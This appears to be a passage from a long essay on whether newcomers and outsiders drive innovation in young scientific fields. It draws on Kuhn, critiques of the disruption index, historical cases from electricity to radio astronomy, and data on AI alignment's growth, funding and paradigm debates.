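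| Discipline | Correlation between share of beginners and disruption |
|---|---|
| Environmental science | 0.142 |
| Geology | 0.135 |
| Computer science | 0.119 |
| Mathematics | 0.118 |
| Physics | 0.114 |
| Sociology | 0.098 |
| Biology | 0.097 |
| Medicine | 0.087 |
| History | 0.075 |

These figures show no clear relationship with a field's maturity. Computer science and mathematics have nearly identical correlations, although computer science dates from the twentieth century and mathematics is ancient. Sociology, the kind of field whose open disagreements led Kuhn to the idea of a paradigm, ranks below physics. The correlation also rose from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s, even as most of these disciplines aged. The rise could reflect changes in publishing or in the database as much as any change in what beginners contribute.

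The categories are too broad. "Biology" combines plant taxonomy with fields that are a decade old, and a strong advantage for beginners in one could cancel out a disadvantage in the other. The database also divides the disciplines into smaller fields, so somebody could group those by age and calculate the correlation for each group, but this would still leave out experienced researchers who move in from other fields.

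### Whether the disruption index measures innovation

A more basic problem is what the study means by disruption. It scores each paper with the disruption index,

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. The idea is that later authors stop citing earlier work when a paper replaces it, but cite the two together when the paper builds on it.

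Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject this inference. They mainly criticize a paper published in *Science* earlier that year, which used the index to argue that scientists become less disruptive as they age, but they extend the criticism to other versions of the index. Authors cite papers for many reasons, including to persuade readers or to signal which tradition they belong to, so a change in which papers they cite shows only that their references have changed. A paper can also score well with almost no influence. If only two later papers cite it without citing its references, and one cites it along with them, its score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

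Their most striking evidence is the *Science* paper's own country data. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, 57.5% and 56%. China's share was 26.9%, although its scientists had careers of about the same average length. The ten highest-ranking countries published an average of 1,836 papers, against 27,196 for the ten lowest. Unless Iraqi and Nigerian scientists were making breakthroughs at an extraordinary rate, the index must be measuring something else. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that it may reflect the position of small or underfunded research systems, or authors who replace internationally known references with local ones.

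The same objection applies to beginners, because they cite differently too. *Beginner's Charm* reports that teams with more beginners cite less popular papers, and interprets this as a sign of broader reading. But obscure references can raise the score on their own, regardless of what a paper says. In an invented example, two papers each receive ten citations. The first has famous references, so six of its citing papers also cite at least one of them, and 200 other papers cite only the references. Its score is (4 − 6)/210, or about −0.01. The second has obscure references, so only one of its citing papers also cites any of them, and five other papers cite only the references. Its score is (9 − 1)/15, or about 0.53.

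*Beginner's Charm* avoids this problem with a second measure, based on whether a paper's references come from journals that authors rarely cite together. Teams with more beginners make more of these unusual combinations. This is evidence that beginners draw on different sources, but not that they use them well. Teams with more beginners receive fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive papers tend to do well.

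Li, Lin and Wu (2025) also defend the index in *Innovation by Displacement*, drawing on interviews with scientists and landmark papers chosen by the journal *Nature*. They conclude that breakthroughs stand out because they displace dominant ideas, not merely because they combine sources in a new way. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, for instance, had only seven references, all conventional for a young logician, but it changed what logic was about. This is reasonable support for the idea that displacement matters, but weaker support for using the index across millions of ordinary papers. Even if most breakthroughs score highly, most papers with high scores may not be breakthroughs, as the figures for countries suggest.

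Other recent work also gives reasons for caution. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that earlier findings based on the index may mostly concern generalization rather than the capacity to produce foundational work. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, propose judging an index by whether it can identify papers already known to be highly disruptive, and do so better than a simple citation count. They found substantial limitations in every widely studied index they tested.

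The criticism also applies to the star-death study's conclusion that entrants had not radically disrupted their new subfields, because Azoulay and colleagues used a version of the same index to reach it. If the index doesn't measure disruption, some of those entrants may have changed a subfield's basic assumptions undetected. The findings that non-collaborators published more after a star's death, and that the additional papers were often highly cited, do not depend on the index.

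## What the early years of new fields show

Electricity is Kuhn's main example of a field acquiring its first paradigm, and Benjamin Franklin, who supplied it, looks like an ideal outsider. He had two years of formal schooling and ran a printing business in Philadelphia, far from the European academies. In the mid-1740s he saw a travelling lecturer perform electrical experiments. Soon after, Peter Collinson, a London merchant and member of the Royal Society, sent Franklin's subscription library a glass tube for generating charge, with notes on how to use it. By 1747 Franklin was writing to Collinson that rubbing the tube doesn't create electricity but only moves a single fluid from one body to another, so that one body gains exactly what the other loses.

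His rivals had no training in electricity either, since nobody offered any. Stephen Gray, who discovered that charge can travel along a thread, had been a dyer. Charles Dufay, who distinguished two kinds of electricity, had been an army officer before he turned to chemistry. Nollet had studied theology, William Watson was a London apothecary, and one of the two men who independently discovered the Leyden jar was the dean of a cathedral. The other, Pieter van Musschenbroek, comes closest to being an insider because he was a professor of natural philosophy, but his degree was in medicine.

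Franklin was newer to the subject than Nollet, who had assisted Dufay in the 1730s. Franklin's case fits Kuhn's mechanism, as does Watson's. Watson took up electricity around 1745 and reached a similar one-fluid theory at about the same time as Franklin. But electrical experiments were a craze in the 1740s, and many people who tried them contributed nothing. We don't know how many newcomers there were, so we can't tell from these two successes whether newcomers did better per person than Nollet's generation.

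Franklin was more clearly an outsider in social position. In his *Autobiography* he recalls hearing that members of the Royal Society had laughed at one of his papers. He also says that Nollet at first refused to believe such work came from America and supposed that his enemies in Paris had made it up. These reactions did Franklin little lasting harm. In May 1752 French experimenters followed his instructions and drew sparks from an iron rod during a thunderstorm, and the Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal the next year. Franklin had the advantage that strangers could reproduce his results, which newcomers to a field without shared standards often lack.

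### Counting innovators in X-ray astronomy

X-ray astronomy is a better field in which to count outsiders, because it has a clear starting date and its early members are easy to trace. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so nobody could look for them in the sky before there were rockets. From 1949, Herbert Friedman's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory measured X-rays from the sun. They were so weak that no detector of the time could have picked them up from other stars like it, and most astronomers saw little point in looking beyond the sun.

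Riccardo Giacconi, a young Italian physicist trained in cosmic-ray research, began looking for X-rays from beyond the solar system in 1959, while working for a small company in Massachusetts. The eminent cosmic-ray physicist Bruno Rossi had suggested the subject. In June 1962 Giacconi's team launched a rocket that spent a few minutes above the atmosphere and recorded a strong X-ray source in the direction of the constellation Scorpius. The team used a larger detector than earlier groups had, with a shield borrowed from cosmic-ray research that helped reject false counts.

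Giacconi and Friedman were both physicists with no training in astronomy, but only Giacconi was a newcomer, since Friedman had already done a decade of rocket work. Giacconi is therefore a less clear example than he seems of an outsider succeeding where specialists had not tried. Friedman's group also did well once the field had opened up. In 1963 it located the Scorpius source more precisely, and in 1964 it showed that the Crab Nebula emits X-rays.

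In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh used X-ray astronomy to examine whether marginal scientists produce more innovations, as sociologists had often supposed. The usual argument was that focused naïveté leads marginal people to attack problems that specialists consider impossible or uninteresting. Giacconi's search for cosmic X-rays fits that description, but Gieryn and Hirsh doubted that marginal scientists are more innovative in general.

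Two critics answered Gieryn and Hirsh in the same journal in 1984. The psychologist Simonton wrote "Is the marginality effect all that marginal?", which he lists in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own publications. Handberg (1984) wrote *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh*. Gieryn and Hirsh then replied to both. The critics' notes were two and three pages long, so the exchange still rested on one specialty. Such a dispute is hard to settle with evidence from one specialty, and this would be true in any young field.

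One reason is that marginality has so many meanings. A scientist may be young, new to the specialty, trained elsewhere, employed outside a university or based far from the main centres. Suppose that each of these is true of 30% of scientists and that they are unrelated. The share who are marginal in at least one way is then

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Nearly all the innovators are marginal in some way, but so are 83% of the non-innovators. A historian who studies only the innovators would therefore overestimate how distinctive marginality is.

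Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether migrants from other fields have an advantage. Suppose a specialty has 100 migrants and 50 insiders, and 12 migrants and 3 insiders produce important innovations. The migrants' rate is 12% and the insiders' is 6%, so R, the relative rate, is 2. But even if migrants had no advantage, they would produce at least 12 of the 15 innovations about one time in five. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, although the best estimate is still that migrants innovate at twice the insiders' rate.

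Timing may matter even more. Hirsh's history of the specialty, *Glimpsing an invisible universe* (1985), has a chapter called "Migrants and money". People who move into a field once it has grants are in a very different position from those who got there first. Whoever flew the first good detector had the whole sky to survey. The invented specialty below has no insiders in its first five years, when discoveries are easy, and equal numbers of insiders and outsiders in the next ten.

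| | Outsiders | Their innovations | Rate | Insiders | Their innovations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Next ten years | 50 | 5 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Both periods | 60 | 10 | 17% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Outsiders and insiders did equally well in the only period when both were working in the field. Outsiders seem to do 1.7 times as well over the two periods combined only because they arrived before there was anybody to compete with. A fair test therefore has to compare people who were working in the field at the same time, but a field may have no insiders in its first years.

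How much each person publishes can bias the count in the other direction. Simonton's catalogue summarizes his study of ten distinguished psychologists, which supported the idea that a researcher's ratio of major works to total output stays roughly constant over a career. If that holds generally, people who write more papers have more chances to write an important one. Suppose that 2% of everyone's papers are important. An insider with 20 papers in the specialty has a 33% chance of writing at least one important paper, while a migrant with 4 has an 8% chance. Per person, the migrant looks much worse, though the two are equally good per paper. (Ten eminent psychologists are a narrow basis for the general rule, especially as Simonton chose them for their success.)

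Simonton also proposed a model in which creative output depends more on how long people have worked in a profession than on their age. Output rises for some years, peaks and then declines. If changing fields restarts this curve, a forty-year-old physicist who moves to a new specialty should begin near the bottom, as a graduate student would. Of the two traits in Kuhn's phrase "very young or very new", only newness would then matter. This would also suggest that newcomers do their best work only after some years in the field.

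Evidence from prize contests favours outsiders. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that InnoCentive's solvers were more likely to win if their expertise lay further from the problem's field. But the sponsor had already chosen the problem and described what a solution had to do, and the judges didn't know who had sent each entry, so contestants avoided most of the difficulties that newcomers face in a field without a paradigm. Their success is a reason to think that outsiders' ideas can be good, but it is weak evidence of how those ideas would fare where nobody agrees on the problem.

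### The phage group

Historians often credit physicists with founding molecular biology, and Max Delbrück is the usual example. He trained in theoretical physics and worked in Berlin as an assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner. Niels Bohr had suggested that the study of life might require principles that physics lacked, and Delbrück hoped to find them in heredity. In 1937 he moved to the California Institute of Technology, then the centre of fruit-fly genetics. He found the fly papers forbidding because they were full of long strings of gene notation, and he made little progress with them.

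Delbrück turned instead to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Emory Ellis, a biochemist at the same institute, was already growing them and showed him how. A phage experiment took less than a day and needed little equipment, and its results could be counted because each virus leaves a visible hole in a film of bacteria. Delbrück had failed to master a well-developed field but could reach the frontier of a new one within months, as we would expect from Jones's burden-of-knowledge argument. He still needed someone already working in the new field to teach him.

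Max Delbrück's best-known contribution was mathematical. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria asked how bacteria become resistant to a virus. If exposure to the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the number of resistant bacteria should vary little between similar cultures, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from random mutations before exposure, an early mutation will leave many resistant descendants and a late one only a few. A few cultures should therefore have very many resistant bacteria, and the variance should be far greater than the mean. They found that the variance was far greater than the mean, so the mutations had occurred before exposure.

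Luria thought of the experiment and Delbrück worked out the theory. Dietrich and Harman include Luria among the physicists who responded to *What Is Life?*, Erwin Schrödinger's 1943 lectures on heredity. But Luria's degree was in medicine, and he was working on phage before Schrödinger gave the lectures. He and Delbrück shared the 1969 Nobel Prize with Alfred Hershey, who had trained in chemistry and bacteriology. Delbrück was the only physicist of the three, so the group's success owed much to people who already knew about microbes.

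The physicists were also wrong about what they would find. Heredity turned out to depend on ordinary chemistry rather than the new principles that had attracted Delbrück. The first strong evidence that genes are made of DNA came in 1944 from Oswald Avery, a physician who had spent three decades studying the bacteria that cause pneumonia. Delbrück's circle was slow to build on it. The physicists' main contributions were a simple system to study and a habit of asking questions they could answer by counting.

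Delbrück also made the field easier for others to enter. In 1944 he persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven viruses, so that laboratories could compare their results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor taught newcomers the standard experiments. These experiments were exemplars in Kuhn's sense, and the group created them deliberately. Seymour Benzer, a physicist who took the course in 1948, mapped the inside of a single gene in the 1950s, and this work is as important as most of what the founders did.

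Benzer's success is one reason to doubt that the first entrants always do best. He had fewer easy problems to choose from than Delbrück, but the course let him learn in a few weeks what the founders had taken years to work out. However, most of the people who took the course over its more than twenty years did nothing comparable. One would need to follow all of them to know whether later physicists did better or worse than early ones, and how both compared with the biologists.

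### Radio astronomy

Engineers and physicists founded radio astronomy while most astronomers took little notice. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky of Bell Telephone Laboratories was looking for the causes of static on transatlantic radio calls when he found a faint hiss coming from the Milky Way. Grote Reber, a radio engineer, read Jansky's reports and built a dish nine metres across in his mother's garden in Illinois. For most of a decade he was almost the only person studying radio waves from the sky. Incumbents had no old ideas about cosmic radio waves to defend, so neither man had to overcome that kind of resistance.

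Radio astronomy grew after the Second World War, when scientists who had worked on radar returned to civilian research. Martin Ryle in Cambridge, Bernard Lovell in Manchester and Joseph Pawsey in Sydney led the main groups. They knew how to build sensitive receivers and combine the signals from several aerials, which an optical astronomer of the time would have needed years to learn. Some of them began with surplus military equipment.

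The radio groups in turn had to learn astronomy. Ryle at first believed that most of the small, bright radio sources were unusual stars in our own galaxy. The astronomers Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle argued that many were far outside it. The Cambridge group then measured the position of Cygnus A, one of the strongest sources, precisely enough for Walter Baade and Rudolph Minkowski to look for it with the large telescope on Palomar Mountain. They found a distant galaxy at that position and reported it in 1954. Showing that Gold and Hoyle were right had required both radio and optical methods.

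A worse mistake followed in 1955, when Ryle's group published a survey of almost two thousand sources and used it to argue against Hoyle's steady-state theory of the universe. The Sydney group had surveyed part of the same sky, and its list hardly matched the Cambridge one. Many of the fainter Cambridge sources turned out to be several weak signals that the telescope had blended into one. Ryle's conclusion that the universe had changed over time survived, but it took better surveys to establish it.

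The Sydney group could catch this error because both teams were measuring the same sky and agreed on what a source was. Optical astronomers also provided an independent check on results from the new radio instruments, since they could already measure distances, classify galaxies and interpret spectra. A newcomer with a correct result could usually convince people within a few years.

Later entrants to radio astronomy had different backgrounds from the founders. By the 1960s the Cambridge group was training its own research students. One of them, Jocelyn Bell, discovered pulsars in 1967 when she noticed a strange, regular signal in her data. She was young, as Kuhn would have expected, but she was an insider by training. She had helped to build the telescope and knew its output well enough to see that the signal was neither interference nor an ordinary source. Optical astronomers also contributed.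 In 1963 Maarten Schmidt worked out from the spectrum of the radio source 3C 273 that it was extremely distant, which made it the first recognized quasar.

Radio and X-ray astronomy were new but not preparadigmatic in Kuhn's full sense, because they extended an old science that already had standards. Phage researchers had less to inherit, but they soon agreed to use the same viruses and methods. Early electricity is the only one of these four cases in which rival schools disagreed about fundamentals for decades. It is also the case in which we know least about the people who tried and failed.

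### Histories of success

These stories are famous because the outsiders succeeded, which makes them poor evidence of how often outsiders succeed. The book that Dietrich and Harman introduce has the same limitation. They asked their contributors which features of a scientist's earlier training had allowed innovative work in biology. That is a sensible question for a history of innovation, but it applies only to scientists who did innovate.

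Dietrich and Harman find in their introduction that many of the outsiders were very confident, often to the point of arrogance. Suppose that 80% of successful outsiders are arrogant. That would suggest that arrogance helps if only 40% of unsuccessful outsiders are arrogant, makes no difference if 80% are, and does harm if 95% are. A collection of successes gives only the first figure, so it can't show whether arrogance helped. The same is true of patrons, imported analogies and ignorance of the obstacles, which they also discuss.

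The few less successful cases in the book are therefore especially useful. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation supported both Linus Pauling, who brought structural chemistry to biology, and Nicolas Rashevsky, who wanted to turn biology into a mathematical science. Pauling helped to found molecular biology. Rashevsky's work was too mathematical for the biologists and too biological for the mathematicians, and he ended up starting his own journal. Both men were confident and had a technique that biologists lacked, so confidence, technique and patronage can't explain why one succeeded more than the other.

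The philosopher David Hull wanted to help solve problems in biological classification and was as well placed as anyone to do so, but Dietrich and Harman report that he contributed more to the study of how science works than to any debate about classification. Success in one field also doesn't guarantee success in another. They cite Pauling's later research on vitamin C, at an institute he founded, as an example of free thinking that didn't lead to the best results.

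It is also hard to know whom to credit. Dietrich and Harman found that collaboration was crucial to nearly all their outsiders, often with biologists who had complementary skills. George Price, a chemist by training, brought game theory to the study of animal conflict together with John Maynard Smith, an established evolutionary biologist. Dietrich and Harman think the joint paper would probably never have existed without Maynard Smith's encouragement. Historians could fairly credit it to either man, depending on whether they were looking for outsiders or insiders. The advantage may come from combining the two, and neither group's rate would measure that.

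### When many researchers enter at once

Large databases of papers avoid the worst of this selection, because they include the forgotten ones. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues, who include the economist Benjamin Jones, measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's recent papers had cited:

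pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a and b are lists of how often the old and new papers cite each journal, and the fraction is their cosine similarity. The pivot ranges from 0, when the new papers cite the same journals in the same proportions as the old ones, to 1, when the two lists have no journal in common.

The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their papers were to be among the most cited in their field and year. Hill and colleagues call this the *pivot penalty*. It appeared in nearly every field they examined and at all career stages, and it has grown over the past five decades. That growth fits Jones's argument that each field takes longer and longer to learn.

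Researchers usually choose when to pivot, however, and some may do so because their old work is going badly. This is less of a problem with the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly made a new topic urgent in early 2020. People from many disciplines moved into it at the same time, including some who had never worked on viruses, and their reasons had more to do with the emergency than with how their careers were going.

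The penalty also appeared in COVID-19 research. Papers on the disease received far more citations than other papers, but among them, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worst. Researchers whose earlier work was close to the topic kept their advantage, even though the topic was new and had many open questions. This is probably the best evidence about what happens when outsiders rush into a subject, and it counts against the idea that newness alone puts them on equal terms with insiders. An economist could still have gained citations by moving into the topic, while doing much worse there than a virologist.

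However, COVID-19 research had established theories and methods from the start. The disease was new, but virologists had studied other coronaviruses for decades, epidemiologists had standard models of how infections spread, and doctors knew how to run a clinical trial. Outsiders therefore faced experienced incumbents with methods that worked, as they would in a mature field. The penalty for outsiders could be smaller in fields where incumbents know less, or larger in fields where nobody can check an outsider's work.

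Citations may exaggerate the penalty as well. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Hill's study as evidence that researchers who pivot leave behind their expertise, reputation and professional networks. Losing expertise makes the work worse, but losing reputation or contacts may only make people less likely to notice it. During the pandemic, when thousands of papers appeared within months, readers had good reason to rely on names they recognized.

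### Students who change discipline

Students have little reputation to lose, so studying them is one way to separate these explanations. Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the size of each change by how much the vocabulary of published abstracts differed between the two subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from physics to astronomy scores 0.32, close to the average change of 0.305, and moving from psychology to neuroscience scores 0.64.

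The average change reduced an applicant's chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points from a baseline of 15.0%, a relative fall of 5.3%. This estimate allows for grades, test scores, the applicant's earlier university and several other characteristics. The penalty is small, about the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. The estimate is uncertain, because the difference was statistically significant for only two of the study's three measures of distance. If it is right, part of the penalty comes from doubts about whether applicants understand the field they are entering, which an insider's recommendation can ease. Patrons and collaborators may have done something similar for Price and Pauling.

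The students who enrolled then took longer to finish. At any given time, those who made the average change of subject graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than comparable students who stayed in theirs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, so it is clearer that the rate was lower than how much lower it was. Some of these students were slower, and others may never have finished.

A high failure rate could be worth accepting if a few of the students who changed subject did outstanding work. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Students who had changed subject published about as much as the others and received about as many citations. They were no more likely to reach the top fifth of their cohort for citations, and the evidence that they were more likely to reach the top fifth for publications was weak and inconsistent. But a contribution like Delbrück's is far rarer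 than a place in the top fifth, and a study of several thousand students could easily miss an advantage that appears in only one career in a thousand.

These students match Kuhn's description better than most of the people discussed in this debate, because they were young and new to the field. They hadn't spent decades in another discipline, so old habits and lost networks probably explain less of their difficulty than they would for an established scientist who changes fields. Missing knowledge is a more likely cause. Students who arrive without the usual undergraduate courses have to take them while their classmates begin research, and this delay would lower their graduation rate even if they were just as able.

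The comparison is still imperfect. If admissions committees demanded more of applicants who changed subject, those who enrolled were unusually strong, so Xiang and colleagues think the true penalties after enrolment are probably larger than their estimates. But people who change subject once may be more likely to leave again, in which case some of the slower graduation is due to the students and not the change. The publication figures also depend on matching names, and the researchers recorded zero publications for the 28% of enrolled students for whom they found no record.

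Xiang and colleagues don't report whether the penalty was smaller in newer subjects. The applicants in their study chose among 119 fields, and the researchers suggest that outsiders may be more welcome in some than in others. Sorting those fields by age would be a useful next step, though even the youngest was already established enough to have its own doctorate.

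## Whether AI alignment is a young field or an established one

More than a thousand people now work full time on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, and its largest funder expects to give over a billion dollars in 2026. People who hope that outsiders will transform alignment often still picture a small field with few incumbents and no exemplars. Researchers do still disagree about what the central problem is, much more deeply in some parts of the field than in others.

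### How many people work on it

In September 2025, about 620 people were doing technical AI safety research at 68 organizations, and about 490 were working on AI safety policy, governance and advocacy at 45. These are rough estimates in full-time equivalents, based largely on the organizations' websites. A similar estimate for 2022 gave 300 technical researchers, so more than half of those working in 2025 had arrived within three years, even if nobody had left. Research fellowships expect to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, which would mean that newcomers outnumber experienced researchers several times over.

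The totals depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people who focus on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The estimate from six months earlier had put OpenAI at 25, including its governance staff. Hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference, so the two counts probably used very different definitions of safety work.

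Paper counts are a third way to judge how established the field is. In 2019 the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety, 0.3% of the total. In 2026 the two counted so far accepted 999, or 8.3%. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so these counts are approximate. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a visible tie to a dedicated safety organization or funder, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with available full text.

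Most of the other 84% presumably came from machine-learning researchers who had begun to write about safety. By affiliation they are outsiders to alignment, but they trained in machine learning, which supplies most of the field's methods. Counting them as insiders rather than outsiders would completely change R, the relative success rate of outsiders.

### Who pays for it

Philanthropic money is far more concentrated than authorship. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), kept by the small-grants platform Manifund, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

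| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025 and would supply 54% in 2026. A standard way to express such concentration is the effective number of funders,

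N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …),

where each s is one funder's share. N equals the actual number of funders if they all give the same amount. Here it was 1.8 in 2025 and would rise to 3.0 in 2026 if everyone gives what they plan to.

These figures are approximate. The table counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025 of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. The donors also overlap. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, so there are fewer independent sources than funds.

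Few people make the funding decisions. The 13 funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety between them, including support staff. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. When the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman wanted to found an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation.

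This is close to the case in Akerlof and Michaillat's model where a field's direction depends on a few judges. If Coefficient Giving held the worse of two views and every other listed funder held the better one, the better view would have had only 28% of the money in 2025. But Coefficient Giving has dozens of grantmakers rather than a single judge, and it backs quite different approaches. In 2026 it recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, which runs experiments on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that combines alignment theory with experiments. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first.

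Much of this funding is hard for a newcomer without a reputation to apply for. Only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for certain kinds of project, but it usually finds grantees through its own research. Its 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that takes applications from individuals, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200, which is enough for a small experiment but not for a long-term position.

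These funders matter much less to people who already have a university or company salary. Only 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, or about 5%, acknowledged Open Philanthropy, which was still acknowledged far more often than any other philanthropic funder. Governments have also begun to pay for alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced the first 60 grants from a £27 million programme whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Control over money is therefore a serious barrier mainly for people who want to work at the independent organizations, which do much of the theoretical work.

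### Whether it has a paradigm

The organizers of AFFINE, a month-long training seminar first held in 2026, make a strong version of the case that alignment is still preparadigmatic. They write that researchers have been "unable to state the core problems in satisfactory terms", because existing concepts of mind, values and goals are inadequate. They think most current work borrows the language of other sciences to make progress on related problems, such as controlling weak or moderately strong systems, and that solving these would not amount to aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people.

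The organizers blame incentives for part of this. Funders and colleagues reward work they can easily understand, and most training programmes expect results within months. A newcomer can meet that deadline only by accepting somebody else's framing of the problem. If so, a field can train hundreds of newcomers without benefiting from their lack of commitment, because they succeed fastest by adopting an existing framing. AFFINE has an interest in this diagnosis, since it offers the slower training that would address the problem, but the pressure it describes is plausible for anyone on a six-month grant.

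Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks people in the field often misunderstand what "preparadigmatic" implies. He cites Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners recognize as acute, so a school wins when it solves a problem that its rivals also consider important. Wentworth advises researchers in such a field to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames and strategy. Kwa would instead have them find out what other groups consider important, then attack those problems in their own way. He names five researchers whose approaches differ widely, from Nate Soares, known for theoretical work, to David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks.

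Kwa's advice suits outsiders well if there are problems that all five groups care about. An outsider who solved one wouldn't need a reputation, just as Franklin didn't need one once others had drawn sparks from the iron rod. But AFFINE complains that nobody has stated the most important problem precisely enough for a solution to be recognizable. The two positions are compatible if the groups agree on some smaller problems but not on the most important one.

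Kwa also doubts that Kuhn's scheme is a good guide to alignment. He says it lacks clear empirical support beyond the case studies in Kuhn's book, and that he would change his mind if somebody gave terms like "normal science" measurable definitions and tested them on data since the 1960s. He adds that Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, where people may disagree about what an explanation is. AI safety researchers want to produce a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, so they agree much more about their goals and are mainly confused about how to reach them.

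This last argument is only partly convincing. Engineers who agree on a goal can normally test competing designs by building them, but nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how far results from today's models will carry over to one. If they carry over fully, experiments can settle disputes about methods, but if they don't carry over at all, two schools can agree on the goal and on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a method will work.

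### A paradigm from neuroscience

Interpretability has the best claim to be an exception. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start. It inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. Sharkey's evidence covers each part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm:

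- **Concepts.** Both fields assume that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.
- **Methods.** Interpretability researchers find the inputs that most excite a neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 when they studied vision. They also switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning parts of a brain.
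- **Standards.** Neuroscientists counted it as a contribution to find a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers did the same for an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

Sharkey divides the field's history into "waves", each with a small paradigm of its own. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks contain structure that people can understand. An anomaly then became hard to ignore: many neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. In the second wave, from 2022, researchers tried to recover those features with sparse dictionary learning, which approximates a layer's activity x as

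x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity. There are usually more patterns than neurons, and nearly all the a's are zero on any given input. Researchers hoped that each pattern would represent one feature.

Neuroscientists had used this method since 1996 and had reported neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998. An outsider with the right training could have brought both to interpretability years earlier. Importing methods seems to offer an advantage here, though Sharkey told readers who asked that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time but not a huge amount. Sharkey now considers interpretability a better source of ideas than neuroscience.

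By June 2025, Sharkey thought that the second wave was in crisis. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries missed some features, larger ones split features that had seemed basic, and the method gave mixed results on practical tasks. Newcomers to interpretability therefore start with a list of known failures, as in Kuhn's crises. If Sharkey is right, Kuhn's claim applies more directly to interpretability than to any other part of alignment.

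Sharkey's own career is a small counterexample. Sharkey, one of the second wave's founders, helped introduce sparse dictionary learning to the field in 2022 and now tentatively proposes replacing it with parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's learned weights instead of its activity. One case can't refute a claim about what "almost always" happens, and nobody knows yet whether parameter decomposition will succeed.

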